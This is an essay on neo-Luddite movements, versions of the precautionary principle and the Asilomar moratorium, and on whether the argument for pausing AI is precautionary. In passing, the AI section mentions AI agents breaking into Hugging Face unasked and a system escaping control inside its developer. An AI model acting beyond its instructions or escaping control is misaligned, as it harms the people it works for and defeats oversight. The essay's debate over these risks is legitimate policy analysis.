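Anti-Tech Resistance, founded in France in 2022, takes much of its thinking from Kaczynski. The group believes that "the technological system", the web of interdependent technologies that people have built since the first industrial revolution, is incompatible with wild nature, human nature and freedom, and that nobody can reform it. It wants a revolution that makes industrial technology fail in a cascade, after which people would go back to pre-industrial tools. It describes itself as an above-ground movement, meaning one that acts in the open.

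Anti-Tech Resistance takes its claim about reform seriously enough to oppose other critics. In February 2025, during an international AI summit in Paris, the group held its own counter-summit and disrupted another, organised by the writer Éric Sadin, objecting to the invitation of the mayor of Paris, whom it accused of being a pro-AI technocrat. Two months later it attacked an environmental summit for promoting "reformist" solutions. Several left-wing and anti-fascist groups in France call Anti-Tech Resistance reactionary.

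For a group with these beliefs, AI is one part of a larger problem. Neither a pause on frontier AI nor a permanent ban on superintelligence could satisfy Anti-Tech Resistance, because both would leave the power stations, factories and networks running.

Anti-Tech Resistance also adopts an argument from Kaczynski's later book, *Anti-Tech Revolution*, that states and companies compete for power, so any that gives up a useful technology loses to rivals that keep it. The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" make a similar observation about competition but conclude that governments should build the means for a joint slowdown. Kaczynski and his followers think no such agreement can hold.

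### Would people be better off without it?

The most serious objection to the anti-industrial view is that industrial technology has made people's lives longer and more comfortable. Reason's *Rage Against the Machines* makes this objection in a hostile report on a neo-Luddite conference in New York in February 2001. The reporter writes that world life expectancy was 30 years in 1900 and had since risen to 66. He adds that people want these technologies, citing the more than 500 million motor vehicles in the world in 2000.

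The reporter is just as critical of what Sale would put in their place. Sale favoured "bioregions", areas with natural boundaries that would meet all their own needs without trading even food. The reporter points out that wheat, apples and potatoes are not native to the Pacific Northwest. Sale also accepted that some regions would become aristocracies or theocracies.

Mander replies, in a list of rules that Singer transcribed, that people should judge a technology by who gains most from it and what it does to nature and other people, not by how it benefits them personally. This is a fair answer to the point about cars, because people may buy cars in a city planned for drivers without ever having wanted such a city. It is a poor answer on life expectancy, because the benefit of children's survival is not confined to a few users, and a critic who counts all the consequences has to count that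 one too.

Kaczynski faced the objection more directly, conceding that many people would die if the system broke down suddenly, because the world can no longer feed its population without advanced technology. He thought freedom and dignity mattered more than a long life. People can make that choice for themselves, but revolutionaries would impose it on billions who disagree.

Critics also accuse neo-Luddites of hypocrisy. Sale mentions an editor, John Davis, who tended to think technology is inherently evil and spread this view using e-mail and a laser printer. The historian Theodore Roszak, in *In Defense of the Living Earth*, admitted to loving films, electricity and the science behind them, and thought a neo-Luddite could make such compromises. The objection is weak, because if modern technology is as hard to escape as neo-Luddites claim, even its opponents would be expected to depend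 on it.

### Guilty until proven innocent

Glendinning condemns her six technologies mostly for harms she considers established, so her case relies little on uncertainty. She never asks anyone to prove a technology safe. Other anti-industrial writers do, and that demand overlaps with the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proven it.

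Mander's 1991 book *In the Absence of the Sacred* recommends ten attitudes to technology, which Photo Arts Magazine's *Nothing Is Sacred* (2013) reproduces. The second is to assume that all technology is "guilty until proven innocent". In 2014 Mander repeated the phrase, called it the precautionary principle, and said that "it must be codified". Stephanie Mills, another neo-Luddite author, defined the principle in much the same words at the 2001 conference.

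A presumption of guilt is only a real test if some technology could pass it, and Mander's other views make that doubtful. He told people always to emphasise the negative because, he said, promoters leave it out. He also believed that every technology has built-in consequences that no user can change. Someone who applied both views might approve a small windmill, but would rarely approve a large industrial system.

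One speaker at the conference, Martin Teitel, openly treated the demand for proof of safety as a tactic. He ran the Council for Responsible Genetics, which campaigned against biotechnology. According to Reason's reporter, someone asked him how a scientist could prove a genetically modified crop safe without the field trials that the precautionary principle would forbid. Teitel replied that it was politically difficult to say he wanted to "shut this science down", so it was safer to say that the work needed to be done safely. He said that in practice the scientists "don't get to do it period".

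The quotation comes from an opponent's article and is evidence only of how one campaigner thought about one technology. Still, it shows that a group can ask for proof of safety while expecting that nobody will ever supply it. PauseAI's demand for "provably safe" AI has the same form as Teitel's, so the wording alone does not show whether PauseAI would accept a proof.

Many neo-Luddites judge technology by standards that a safety test would not measure. Sale proposed asking what purpose a machine serves, whether it concentrates or disperses power, and whether society can afford it. In *Man Vs. Machine*, a review of Sale's book in Reason, the economic historian Joel Mokyr says that the farmer and essayist Wendell Berry wanted any new device to be cheaper, smaller and locally made, to use less energy, and to leave families and communities undisturbed. A bicycle might meet these standards, but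 a frontier AI system would fail even if it never harmed or disobeyed anyone, because it needs huge data centres and only a few large companies can build it.

Mokyr is unsympathetic to the movement, but he calls one element of its thinking "perfectly rational". The consequences of a new technology are unknown, and some have been terrible, as with thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. If people refuse to accept even a tiny chance of catastrophe, he writes, no calculation can prove them wrong. He offers this to explain why such people will always be suspicious of new technology.

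Neo-Luddites and people who accept industrial society have sometimes backed the same halt. Many speakers at the 2001 conference endorsed a call from Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, to give up biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics as too dangerous. Joy had made his career in computing and singled out particular fields, whereas the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, whom Sale quotes, wanted "a moratorium on progress" and said that if this was a Luddite thought, he was a Luddite. Weizenbaum's moratorium is not a pause in the sense used here, because it isn't limited to a defined kind of work.

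### Dismantling in order to learn

The political theorist Langdon Winner's proposal in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) falls between the two traditions. He thought people did not understand how much they had come to depend on technological systems. His remedy was to take some of these systems apart, or disconnect them for a time, and study what happened. People would find out which needs a system met, which habits and institutions had grown up around it, and what they could do without. They could then decide whether to rebuild it, and in what form.

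Like the anti-industrial writers, Winner believes that whole systems can shape a society, whoever owns them. Glendinning cites the same book to support her demand that users design their own tools, and Winner spoke at the 2001 conference. But he left open whether a system had to go. His experiment could end with people restoring the system on better terms, which labour neo-Luddites would welcome and Kaczynski would consider a defeat.

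The method has a limit, since nobody could responsibly switch off a hospital's power supply to find out who depended on it. It also differs from an AI pause, which would prevent new systems but leave existing ones running. In both cases, though, the purpose of stopping is to learn enough to decide whether to continue.

### The case for resistance at work

In *Breaking Things at Work: The Luddites Were Right About Why You Hate Your Job* (2021), Gavin Mueller finds Luddism in workers' struggles across several centuries and uses it to analyse present-day "techno-capitalism", according to a review in *boundary 2*. Merchant's *Blood in the Machine* belongs to the same tradition.

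Jathan Sadowski, a social scientist at Monash University in Australia, argued for the name "Luddite" in a short Monash Lens article, *I'm a Luddite. You should be one, too* (2021). He rejects the idea that people must be either for or against technology, and blames that idea on a misunderstanding of the Luddites. In his book *The Mechanic and the Luddite* (2025), he argues that critics need both the mechanic's understanding of how a machine works and the Luddite's understanding of why somebody built it and whose purposes it serves.

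In practice, people in this tradition seek bargaining power. Sale's survey, though written from the other tradition, describes several examples. Telecommunications workers in Australia went on strike in 1977 against a computer system that threatened their jobs, and won a brief moratorium on new machines. Municipal workers in the Danish town of Farum struck in 1982 for a veto over new technology, but lost after their central union refused to back them. Hollywood's striking screenwriters made the same kind of demand over AI.

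Sabotage was rarer. In October 1975 pressmen at the Washington Post, whose jobs were threatened by computerised typesetting, broke into the pressroom and damaged most of the old presses. The attack resembled the Nottinghamshire knitters' habit of wrecking frames to put pressure on employers. The pressmen already worked with these machines, so they can hardly have damaged them out of hatred for new technology.

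Mokyr's objection to the original Luddites, that a few workers gain at everyone else's expense, applies to this tradition too. In his review of Sale, he says it is hard to think of an invention that made nobody worse off. If each group of losers could block the machine that threatened it, living standards would stop rising. Reason's reporter similarly says that candlemakers could have opposed electric light on the same grounds.

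A labour neo-Luddite can accept all this and still ask who bears the losses. Mokyr himself says that workers who stand to lose their livelihoods are rational to resist, and a gain to the average person does not make up for their loss. They could accept the machine if its owners shared the proceeds. American dockers made roughly that bargain when standard steel containers replaced the loading of loose cargo by hand. Their union accepted containers in exchange for guaranteed annual wages for life.

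Sale tells this story as a defeat. Employers cut the workforce by 90%, the union lost its power, the communities around the docks declined, and union leaders later called the agreement a mistake. But the workers did get an income, and shipping became far cheaper. Compensation answers much of Mokyr's objection, but it does not protect the skill, community or bargaining power that some workers were trying to keep. Where the machine makes these impossible to keep, as the shearing frame did for the croppers, labour neo-Luddites have to choose between accepting the loss and opposing the machine.

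Mueller's definition is also too broad. If most workers' struggles over technology are Luddite, the word adds little to "labour dispute". The book is more of a manifesto than a history, according to boundary 2, which partly excuses the breadth because Mueller is recommending a way of seeing these struggles. But it also means that his use of "Luddite" doesn't establish whether a particular group resembles the movement of 1811.

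### How much either tradition owes to 1811

In *Against Technology*, the literary scholar Steven Jones (2006) traces the Luddites' reputation through Romantic literature, novels and the 1960s counterculture. He asks how an anonymous, collective workers' movement came to stand for a worldwide philosophy and for "an individualistic personal conviction" about technology. In his account, later generations turned angry textile workers into symbols of a longing for the simple life that the workers themselves had not felt. Anti-industrial neo-Luddism is therefore a modern philosophy that took the Luddites' name.

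The neo-Luddites' own writings support him. Glendinning relies on twentieth-century critics such as Mander, Winner and the philosopher Lewis Mumford. Sale traces the movement's fears to Hiroshima, pesticides, the 1984 chemical disaster at Bhopal in India, and Chernobyl. He quotes with approval the economist Charles Cobb, who wrote that the original Luddites "focused on the particular effects of particular machines", while neo-Luddites worry about what dependence on technology does to a whole society.

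Sale nevertheless claimed the Luddites as moral forerunners. He told Chepesiuk in an interview that they had objected to more than the loss of their own livelihoods, and had recognised that machines were hurtful to "commonality", a word the Luddites themselves used. But Sale also attributed to them a concern for nature, which Mokyr rightly calls anachronistic, and treated their campaign as a rebellion against industrial civilisation.

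Luddites and neo-Luddites both reject the idea that a new machine is an improvement simply because it is new or profitable, so Mokyr goes too far the other way when he says that the Luddites and today's "technophobes" have nothing in common. McKusick (2007), reviewing Jones, finds that the book shows "important continuities" in belief and attitude as well as essential differences.

Labour neo-Luddism has the better claim to the name. No organisation connects Mueller, Merchant or Sadowski with General Ludd's followers either, but they share the framework knitters' concerns about pay, skill and who decides how a machine will change the work. A nurses' union that wants a say over AI in hospitals is close to that older movement. Anti-Tech Resistance, which wants industrial society to collapse, is not, even though it is much more hostile to machines.

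## The precautionary principle and what it requires

Mander treated the precautionary principle as a presumption of guilt against technology. The governments and scientists who wrote it down mostly meant something narrower, and their versions differ, but all share the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses asbestos to show why people wanted a rule. Regulators used to disregard possible harms until someone proved a causal link, and by the time researchers had established that asbestos causes lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

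### Three texts

Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. This rules out one reason for delay but does not require anyone to act. Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that someone who takes no precautions still complies with the principle if they don't give uncertainty as their reason.

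A more demanding version came from a January 1998 conference at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in Wisconsin. The 32 participants included scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators. They believed that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt. Their statement, in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to human health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established some of the causal links. It does not require the harm to be serious or the measures to be cost-effective. The participants also wanted decisions to be open and democratic, with every alternative considered, including not going ahead.

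The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) set out how regulators should apply the principle. The Commission also wanted to stop governments from using it as a disguise for protectionism. Regulators may invoke the principle only after they have identified possible harmful effects and a scientific evaluation has failed to determine the risk with enough certainty. Whether to act is then a political decision about how much risk society will accept. Regulators might restrict a product, fund research, inform the public or do nothing.

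A precautionary measure must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, treat similar cases alike, and be consistent with earlier measures. Policymakers must compare the benefits and drawbacks of acting and not acting, and review the measure as the science develops. The European Commission rules out aiming for zero risk. It accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response, but can also be excessive.

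The duty to review means that every such measure must have a condition for lifting it. A restriction stays in force while the data are inadequate and the risk seems too high to impose on society. Meanwhile, researchers must try to fill the gaps in the data. The restriction has no fixed end date because lifting it depends on what they learn.

### Harm, knowledge and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every version of the principle has the same three parts. A harm condition specifies the kind of damage that matters, a knowledge condition specifies how much evidence there must be that the activity could cause it, and a remedy specifies what to do when both conditions are met.

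How demanding the precautionary principle is depends on which harms it covers, how much evidence it requires and what remedy it prescribes. A version that covers any harm applies to far more activities than one limited to irreversible damage. If the evidence threshold is low, a plausible hypothesis may be enough to trigger the remedy, whereas a high threshold might require experiments showing harm. The remedy can be anything from a research grant to a prohibition. Versions are usually called weak if they only rule out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, and strong if they require action against an uncertain threat.

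However, versions of the principle don't all fall on one scale. A rule that requires research at the first hint of danger has a low K but a mild R, so it is hard to say whether it is stronger than a rule that bans products on good evidence. *There is no core to precaution* argues more generally that it makes little sense to rank precautionary principles by strength.

Manson considered the lowest possible K in his "catastrophe principle", which requires a remedy whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because eternal punishment for unbelief is possible. Critics of the wager reply that a different God might punish people who believe for that reason. Manson argued that a precaution, too, could always lead to catastrophe, so the mere possibility of catastrophe is not enough to decide what to do.

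A usable version therefore needs a higher K, but Turner and Hartzell warn against raising it too far. If regulators must have firm evidence before they can recognise a threat, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was designed for. The philosopher David Resnik proposed plausibility as a middle standard. Scientists might judge a threat plausible because it fits what they already know or resembles something that has happened before, even if they cannot estimate its probability.

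### Who has to prove what

The Rio governments did not say who bears the burden of proof. The Wingspread participants placed it on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, went further in its 2001 policy, *We support the precautionary principle*, which requires the proponent to prove "the harmlessness of the activity". The policy also repeats most of Principle 15 but omits the word "cost-effective".

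Critics object that requiring proof of safety would stop all progress, because nobody can prove that an activity will never cause harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a misconception, because an activity's proponents only have to show safety to some agreed threshold. That is a fair defence of most versions of the principle that philosophers have developed, but the Sierra Club's policy contains no threshold. We can't judge whether a demand for proof is reasonable unless the group making it says how much proof would be enough.

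In the EU and many other places, drug companies already have to produce evidence of safety before they can sell a medicine, and similar rules apply to pesticides and food additives. For most other products, consumers and their associations have to demonstrate the danger, according to *The precautionary principle*, EUR-Lex's official summary of EU policy. Regulators may shift the burden of proof to a producer in a particular case, but the European Commission refused to make this a general rule.

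Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much people learn about a product. A company has a reason to study its product if it needs approval, but may prefer not to if the product is presumed safe until somebody proves otherwise. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri therefore suggested sharing the burden. People who want a restriction would have to present some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and the company would have to supply information about its activities.

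| Version | Harm | Knowledge | Remedy | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | No postponing of cost-effective measures | Not stated |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if some causal links are unproven | Precautionary measures of an unspecified kind | On the proponent |
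| European Commission, 2000 | Dangerous effects that conflict with the chosen level of protection | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | Anything from research to a ban, in proportion | Case by case |
| Sierra Club, 2001 | Any potential threat for the burden of proof; serious or irreversible damage for the remedy | Less than full scientific certainty | No postponing of measures, with no mention of cost | On the proponent, who must show harmlessness |

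### Precaution and prevention

Prevention is action against a harm whose probability is considered known or high, while precaution is action against a plausible harm whose probability or extent is uncertain. Restricting asbestos today is prevention, because its link with lung disease is established. Restricting it when doctors only suspected the link would have been precaution.

Decision theorists make a similar distinction between risk, where people know the possible outcomes and can assign them probabilities, and uncertainty, where they know the outcomes but have no reliable probabilities. Under risk, regulators can multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total, or expected utility. This calculation can justify expensive safety measures against a one-in-a-thousand chance of an enormous loss, without the precautionary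 principle. Regulators cannot calculate expected utility under uncertainty, and most defenders of the principle think it is needed in those cases.

Writers use "prevention" and "precaution" inconsistently, and the European Environment Agency lists this among the obstacles to a common understanding of the precautionary principle. Turner and Hartzell, for example, call any step that makes a harm less likely "preventive" and treat such steps as one kind of precaution, along with giving up the activity, limiting the damage and repairing it afterwards.

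*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that the precautionary principle is better justified by risk-avoidance, meaning giving extra weight to bad outcomes, than by a dislike of unknown probabilities. If so, someone could take a precautionary attitude even when the odds are known. Even then, the claim that disaster is likely needs different evidence from the claim that nobody can rule it out.

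### Does the strong version forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005). He defined this version as requiring regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulation creates possible risks too. If a government bans genetically modified crops, it may avoid ecological damage but lose a way of feeding hungry people. Allowing the crops, banning them and doing nothing all carry a possible risk, so the strong version forbids every option.

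Sunstein thought people overlook this because they concentrate on one danger at a time. He considered the weak version trivial, because everyone already accepts that regulators need not wait for absolute proof. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher of science Steel calls the two objections together a dilemma, since they imply that the principle is either trivial or incoherent.

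The charge that the weak version is empty is the easier one to answer. Opponents of regulation have repeatedly used the lack of conclusive proof as a reason to wait, so not everyone accepts the weak version in practice. Steel adds that it limits which methods regulators may use. Where no numerical probabilities are available, a cost-benefit analysis that needs them would leave regulators unable to act, so the weak version requires a different method.

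A common reply to the charge of incoherence is that Sunstein attacked a version of the principle that almost nobody holds. Most formulations require a serious threat, not just any risk. Steel does not think that adding a minimum standard of evidence is enough, because a precaution might have harmful effects that meet the same standard, and the principle would then both recommend and forbid it. He also rejects Per Sandin's suggestion that each use of the principle should address only the danger at issue. In Sandin's example, doctors who give antibiotics before surgery are taking a precaution against infection and need not consider the growth of resistant bacteria. Steel answers that there is no good reason to ignore a serious and plausible side effect.

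#### Gardiner and maximin

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to avoid the contradiction by limiting the principle to certain cases. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), he based it on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin requires only a ranking of outcomes, not their probabilities, but it can lead to foolish choices. Suppose option A yields 7 in one scenario and 6 in the other, while option B yields 15 and 5. Maximin favors A, because its worst result is 6 and B's is 5. But if the first scenario were 99% likely, A would be worth 6.99 on average and B 14.9, and hardly anyone would choose A.

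Gardiner therefore set four conditions. He took the first three from the political philosopher John Rawls and added the last himself. People should follow maximin only when:

- they cannot know the probabilities, or have only very insecure estimates of them
- they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees
- the options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes
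- the outcomes they are considering are realistic, so that only credible threats count

Under these conditions a small sacrifice rules out a disaster, and Sunstein's contradiction does not arise. Steel objects that the conditions also make the decision too easy. Many other rules would give the same answer, and precautions in real disputes usually require large sacrifices. The condition about gains is often the hardest to meet. The gains from a drug that might save thousands of lives matter a great deal to people, so maximin would not apply.

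Gardiner replies that people who disagree about climate change mostly disagree about whether the principle's conditions hold, for example about which outcomes are unacceptable. The principle is useful even if it doesn't settle the matter, because it shows what the two sides would have to argue about.

A rival to maximin is minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what people got and the best they could have got. Sven Ove Hansson compared the two rules using the example of a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink from it. He valued the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5.

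| | The chemical would save the lake | The lake would recover anyway | The lake will die anyway | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Under maximin, we should leave the lake alone, because the worst outcome is then −12 rather than −17. Under minimax regret, we should add the chemical, because the greatest possible regret is then 5 rather than 7. Philosophers have proposed both rules as the correct reading of precaution, so an appeal to precaution does not settle what to do about the lake unless the person making it specifies the rule.

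#### Steel and proportionality

Steel proposes adjusting the three parts of the principle to one another. Regulators first choose a level of safety and define harm as failing to reach it. They then look for the lowest standard of evidence at which the principle does not rule out its own remedy, a requirement he calls consistency. If several precautions meet this requirement, regulators choose the least costly, which he calls efficiency.

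Suppose early animal tests suggest a pesticide causes cancer, and equally weak tests suggest the same of its only replacement. If such weak evidence were enough to trigger a precautionary rule, the rule would both require farmers to switch and forbid them from switching. Regulators would have to require stronger evidence or consider another remedy, such as using less of either pesticide. If better studies then implicated only the original, regulators could use the rule to recommend the switch without contradiction.

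The harms of a precaution count by the same standard as the harms it is meant to prevent, which answers Sunstein's objection. This also makes the principle more complicated than its slogan, because someone who wants to ban an activity has to examine what the ban would do, and may find that only a milder measure meets the standard.

Martin Peterson made a more formal objection in 2006, claiming to prove that any serious version of the principle is inconsistent with reasonable conditions on rational choice. Alan Randall replied that Peterson had assumed people could list every outcome and judge which outcomes are more likely, which they cannot do in the cases that call for precaution. *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* weakens that reply by extending Peterson's results to deep uncertainty and to values that people cannot compare. These results are a problem for anyone who wants a fixed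 decision rule, but they matter less for Principle 15, which only rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

#### Sunstein's own version

In the same book, Sunstein accepted a narrower form of precaution, an "anti-catastrophe principle" for disasters whose probability nobody can estimate. Under this principle, regulators should pay special attention to the worst case and sometimes follow maximin, but they must also weigh the burdens of the precaution and any catastrophe it might cause. Sunstein, the precautionary principle's best-known critic, and Gardiner, one of its main defenders, agree that precaution makes sense against a credible catastrophe when it is not too burdensome.

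### The Asilomar moratorium

Biologists tried a pause of this kind before the principle appeared in any major treaty. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues published a simple way to join pieces of DNA from different sources and copy them in bacteria. Many laboratories could now do such work. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the academy asked Berg to do so.

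In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, published a letter asking scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The halt was voluntary and would last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. Berg's group acknowledged that they were worried about a potential risk rather than a demonstrated one, and that the delay would mean forgoing some worthwhile experiments.

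As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. Watson had signed the letter but now wanted to end the moratorium without new rules. Lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable if an accident hurt someone. On the last day, a large majority agreed that most of the work should resume, with safeguards matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments, such as those using DNA from highly infectious organisms, were to be postponed.

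The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them a few years later, when the feared harms had not appeared. This suggests that the scientists had overestimated the danger, but they learned that by resuming the work under containment. They had lifted the moratorium without proving that recombinant DNA was safe, because they thought they could contain whatever danger remained.

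Agreement was easier to reach than it would be in most industries. The halt covered a few kinds of experiment in a small field that depended largely on public money, and no company yet had a product to lose. The organisers also kept biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda, and the public had almost no say, contrary to what the Wingspread participants would later demand. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed its own temporary halt on the riskier experiments. It let them go ahead the following year, after a panel of residents had studied the evidence and recommended extra safeguards.

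### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defends the opposite default in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to try out new technologies and business models unless opponents make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. In his view, society can deal with most other problems as they arise, through lawsuits, narrow regulations, education and changes in custom.

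The best argument for this is that people discover both the dangers and the uses of a technology by trying it. Nobody in the early 1990s could have listed everything the internet would make possible, and Thierer credits its growth partly to the US government's decision not to make companies get approval first. If regulators had demanded evidence of safety beforehand, they would have prevented the experience that produces it. Many inventions that now protect people also exist only because somebody took a risk.

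Delay can also harm people, but the harm is harder to see. The victims of a dangerous medicine can be identified and can sue, while people who die because a good medicine arrived two years late usually never learn that the delay was to blame. Established firms and trades can exploit this by demanding more study, which keeps competitors out at little political risk. The Commission also worried about disguised protectionism, and the long exclusion of the gig mill is an older example.

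Steel questions how often governments have been too cautious. He reviewed cases that critics had cited as excessive precaution and found that regulators had imposed no restriction in many of them. Where they had imposed one, it was usually limited and easy to reverse, such as the warning label the United States required on products containing the sweetener saccharin. This is good evidence against the critics' examples, but it can't show how many inventions people never attempted because they expected a regulator to reject them.

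Trial and error also depends on being able to recover from the error. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when people expect to learn more later, a reversible option has extra value because it lets them use what they learn. Someone who preserves a rainforest can still cut it down in ten years, but cutting it down now is permanent. This argument does not depend on any special fear of bad outcomes. It does not always favour waiting, because delay can also cause irreversible harm. Greenhouse gases build up while governments hesitate, and patients can die before a treatment arrives.

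Thierer allows restrictions in advance when a harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. A defender of the precautionary principle would accept much weaker evidence if the harm were bad enough. By Thierer's standard, biologists could have stopped their experiments voluntarily in 1974, as they did, but nobody could have forced them to, because even those who called for the halt admitted that they had not demonstrated a risk.

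## Is the case for pausing AI a precautionary argument?

The biologists who halted their own experiments in 1974 admitted that they had not demonstrated any danger. Most campaigners for an AI pause argue in much the same way, and their case has four premises:

1. Advanced AI may cause a catastrophe that people cannot reverse, such as human extinction.
2. Nobody can now show that it will not.
3. A pause would lower the risk.
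4. The cost of a pause is bearable.

They conclude that governments should pause the most advanced AI development until developers can show that it is safe. The argument is precautionary because someone can accept it without knowing how likely the catastrophe is. It also has the three parts that Manson found in every version of the principle: a harm, a standard of knowledge and a remedy. But every premise has serious opponents, and some people who want a halt don't rely on this argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI believe that disaster is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence, so their argument is preventive rather than precautionary.

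### Is the danger more than speculation?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, published an early attack on precaution in AI policy, *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In it, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin recommended an "innovation principle" instead. They argued that most new technologies do more good than harm and pose modest, reversible risks, so governments should encourage them and fix specific problems as they appear. They blamed precautionary bans on genetically modified crops for higher food prices, and for deaths from malnutrition in African countries that delayed approval. They dismissed Elon Musk's warnings about AI as nonsense and quoted a robotics executive who thought a scientist was as likely to build Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, as to build the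 space station by accident out of Lego.

Yet ITIF accepted that precaution makes sense for nuclear power, because a mistake can be catastrophic. Its dispute with supporters of a pause is therefore mostly about whether AI resembles nuclear power or genetically modified crops. Castro and McLaughlin offered little on that question beyond the opinions of two technologists, and they wrote when AI systems could do far less. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 has since shown that AI agents can do serious damage that nobody asked them to do. It only partly supports the first premise, because breaking into a company falls far short of killing everyone.

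Surveys of researchers suggest that the fear extends beyond a fringe. According to PauseAI, AI researchers in general put the chance of a very bad outcome, such as extinction, at 14% on average, with a median of 5%. Among AI safety researchers, the average is 30%, and answers range from 2% to 97%. The group gives no dates for these figures, but it warns that people who fear AI are more likely to go into safety research and that people who expect good things from AI are more likely to build it.

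PauseAI compares developing AI to boarding a plane whose engineers see a 14% chance of a crash. That figure is the mean survey estimate. The median is 5%, which is still far more than passengers would accept. But engineers can base such an estimate on thousands of earlier flights, and there is no comparable record for superintelligent systems. The surveys are therefore decent evidence that the threat is plausible but poor evidence of how probable it is.

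*The Basic Argument for AI Safety* starts from the claim that nobody can reasonably put the chance of superintelligence arriving within five years below 1%. It concludes that if people can't be confident of surviving superintelligence, even a 1% chance justifies urgent research and precautionary measures. This conclusion is modest, since funding safety research would satisfy it. Justifying a pause would require a higher risk, a pause that does little harm, or both.

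The legal scholar John McGinnis draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. He argues that because the benefits of AI are certain and the existential risk is disputed, governments should put off regulating that risk until they know more. Small island states faced a similar argument during the climate negotiations of the early 1990s. Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, answered that "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

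His answer is good if the proof would arrive too late to act on. If AI became dangerous gradually, regulators could wait for smaller accidents and respond to those. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty to halt work toward superintelligence, argues that researchers have no reliable way to predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities, so governments should set conservative limits or risk passing the threshold before they notice.

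### Precaution in law

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law obliges states to regulate AI to guard against the risk of extinction. They derive this obligation from the human right to life combined with the precautionary principle, which they hold is now a general principle of international law and extends beyond the environment.

The precautionary argument for pausing AI has some support in international rulings. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states must take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The World Trade Organization's appeals body has allowed governments to base health measures on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from respected sources. By analogy, a government could defend restrictions on AI without showing that most researchers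 expect a disaster.

The law on precaution is not settled enough to support the argument. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general international law. The International Court of Justice held in 2010 that a precautionary approach may be relevant to a treaty without reversing the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues report both rulings and concede that reversing the burden does not have enough international support. They still think it logical to put the burden on AI developers, who know most about their own systems.

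They want governments to keep AI products off the market until people "fully" understand the possible harms, including any existential threat. Few products could meet that standard. A rule on sales would also fail to cover a system that escaped control inside the company that built it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls for controls on both training and use once developers have trained a system that could cause catastrophic harm in use or do much of the work of developing AI.

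Druzin and colleagues also cite Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle. That principle requires weighing the dangers of the precaution itself, so it supports a pause only after someone has examined the pause's possible effects. Even if the legal argument succeeds, it establishes a duty to regulate, which states could meet with licensing, inspections or research instead of a pause.

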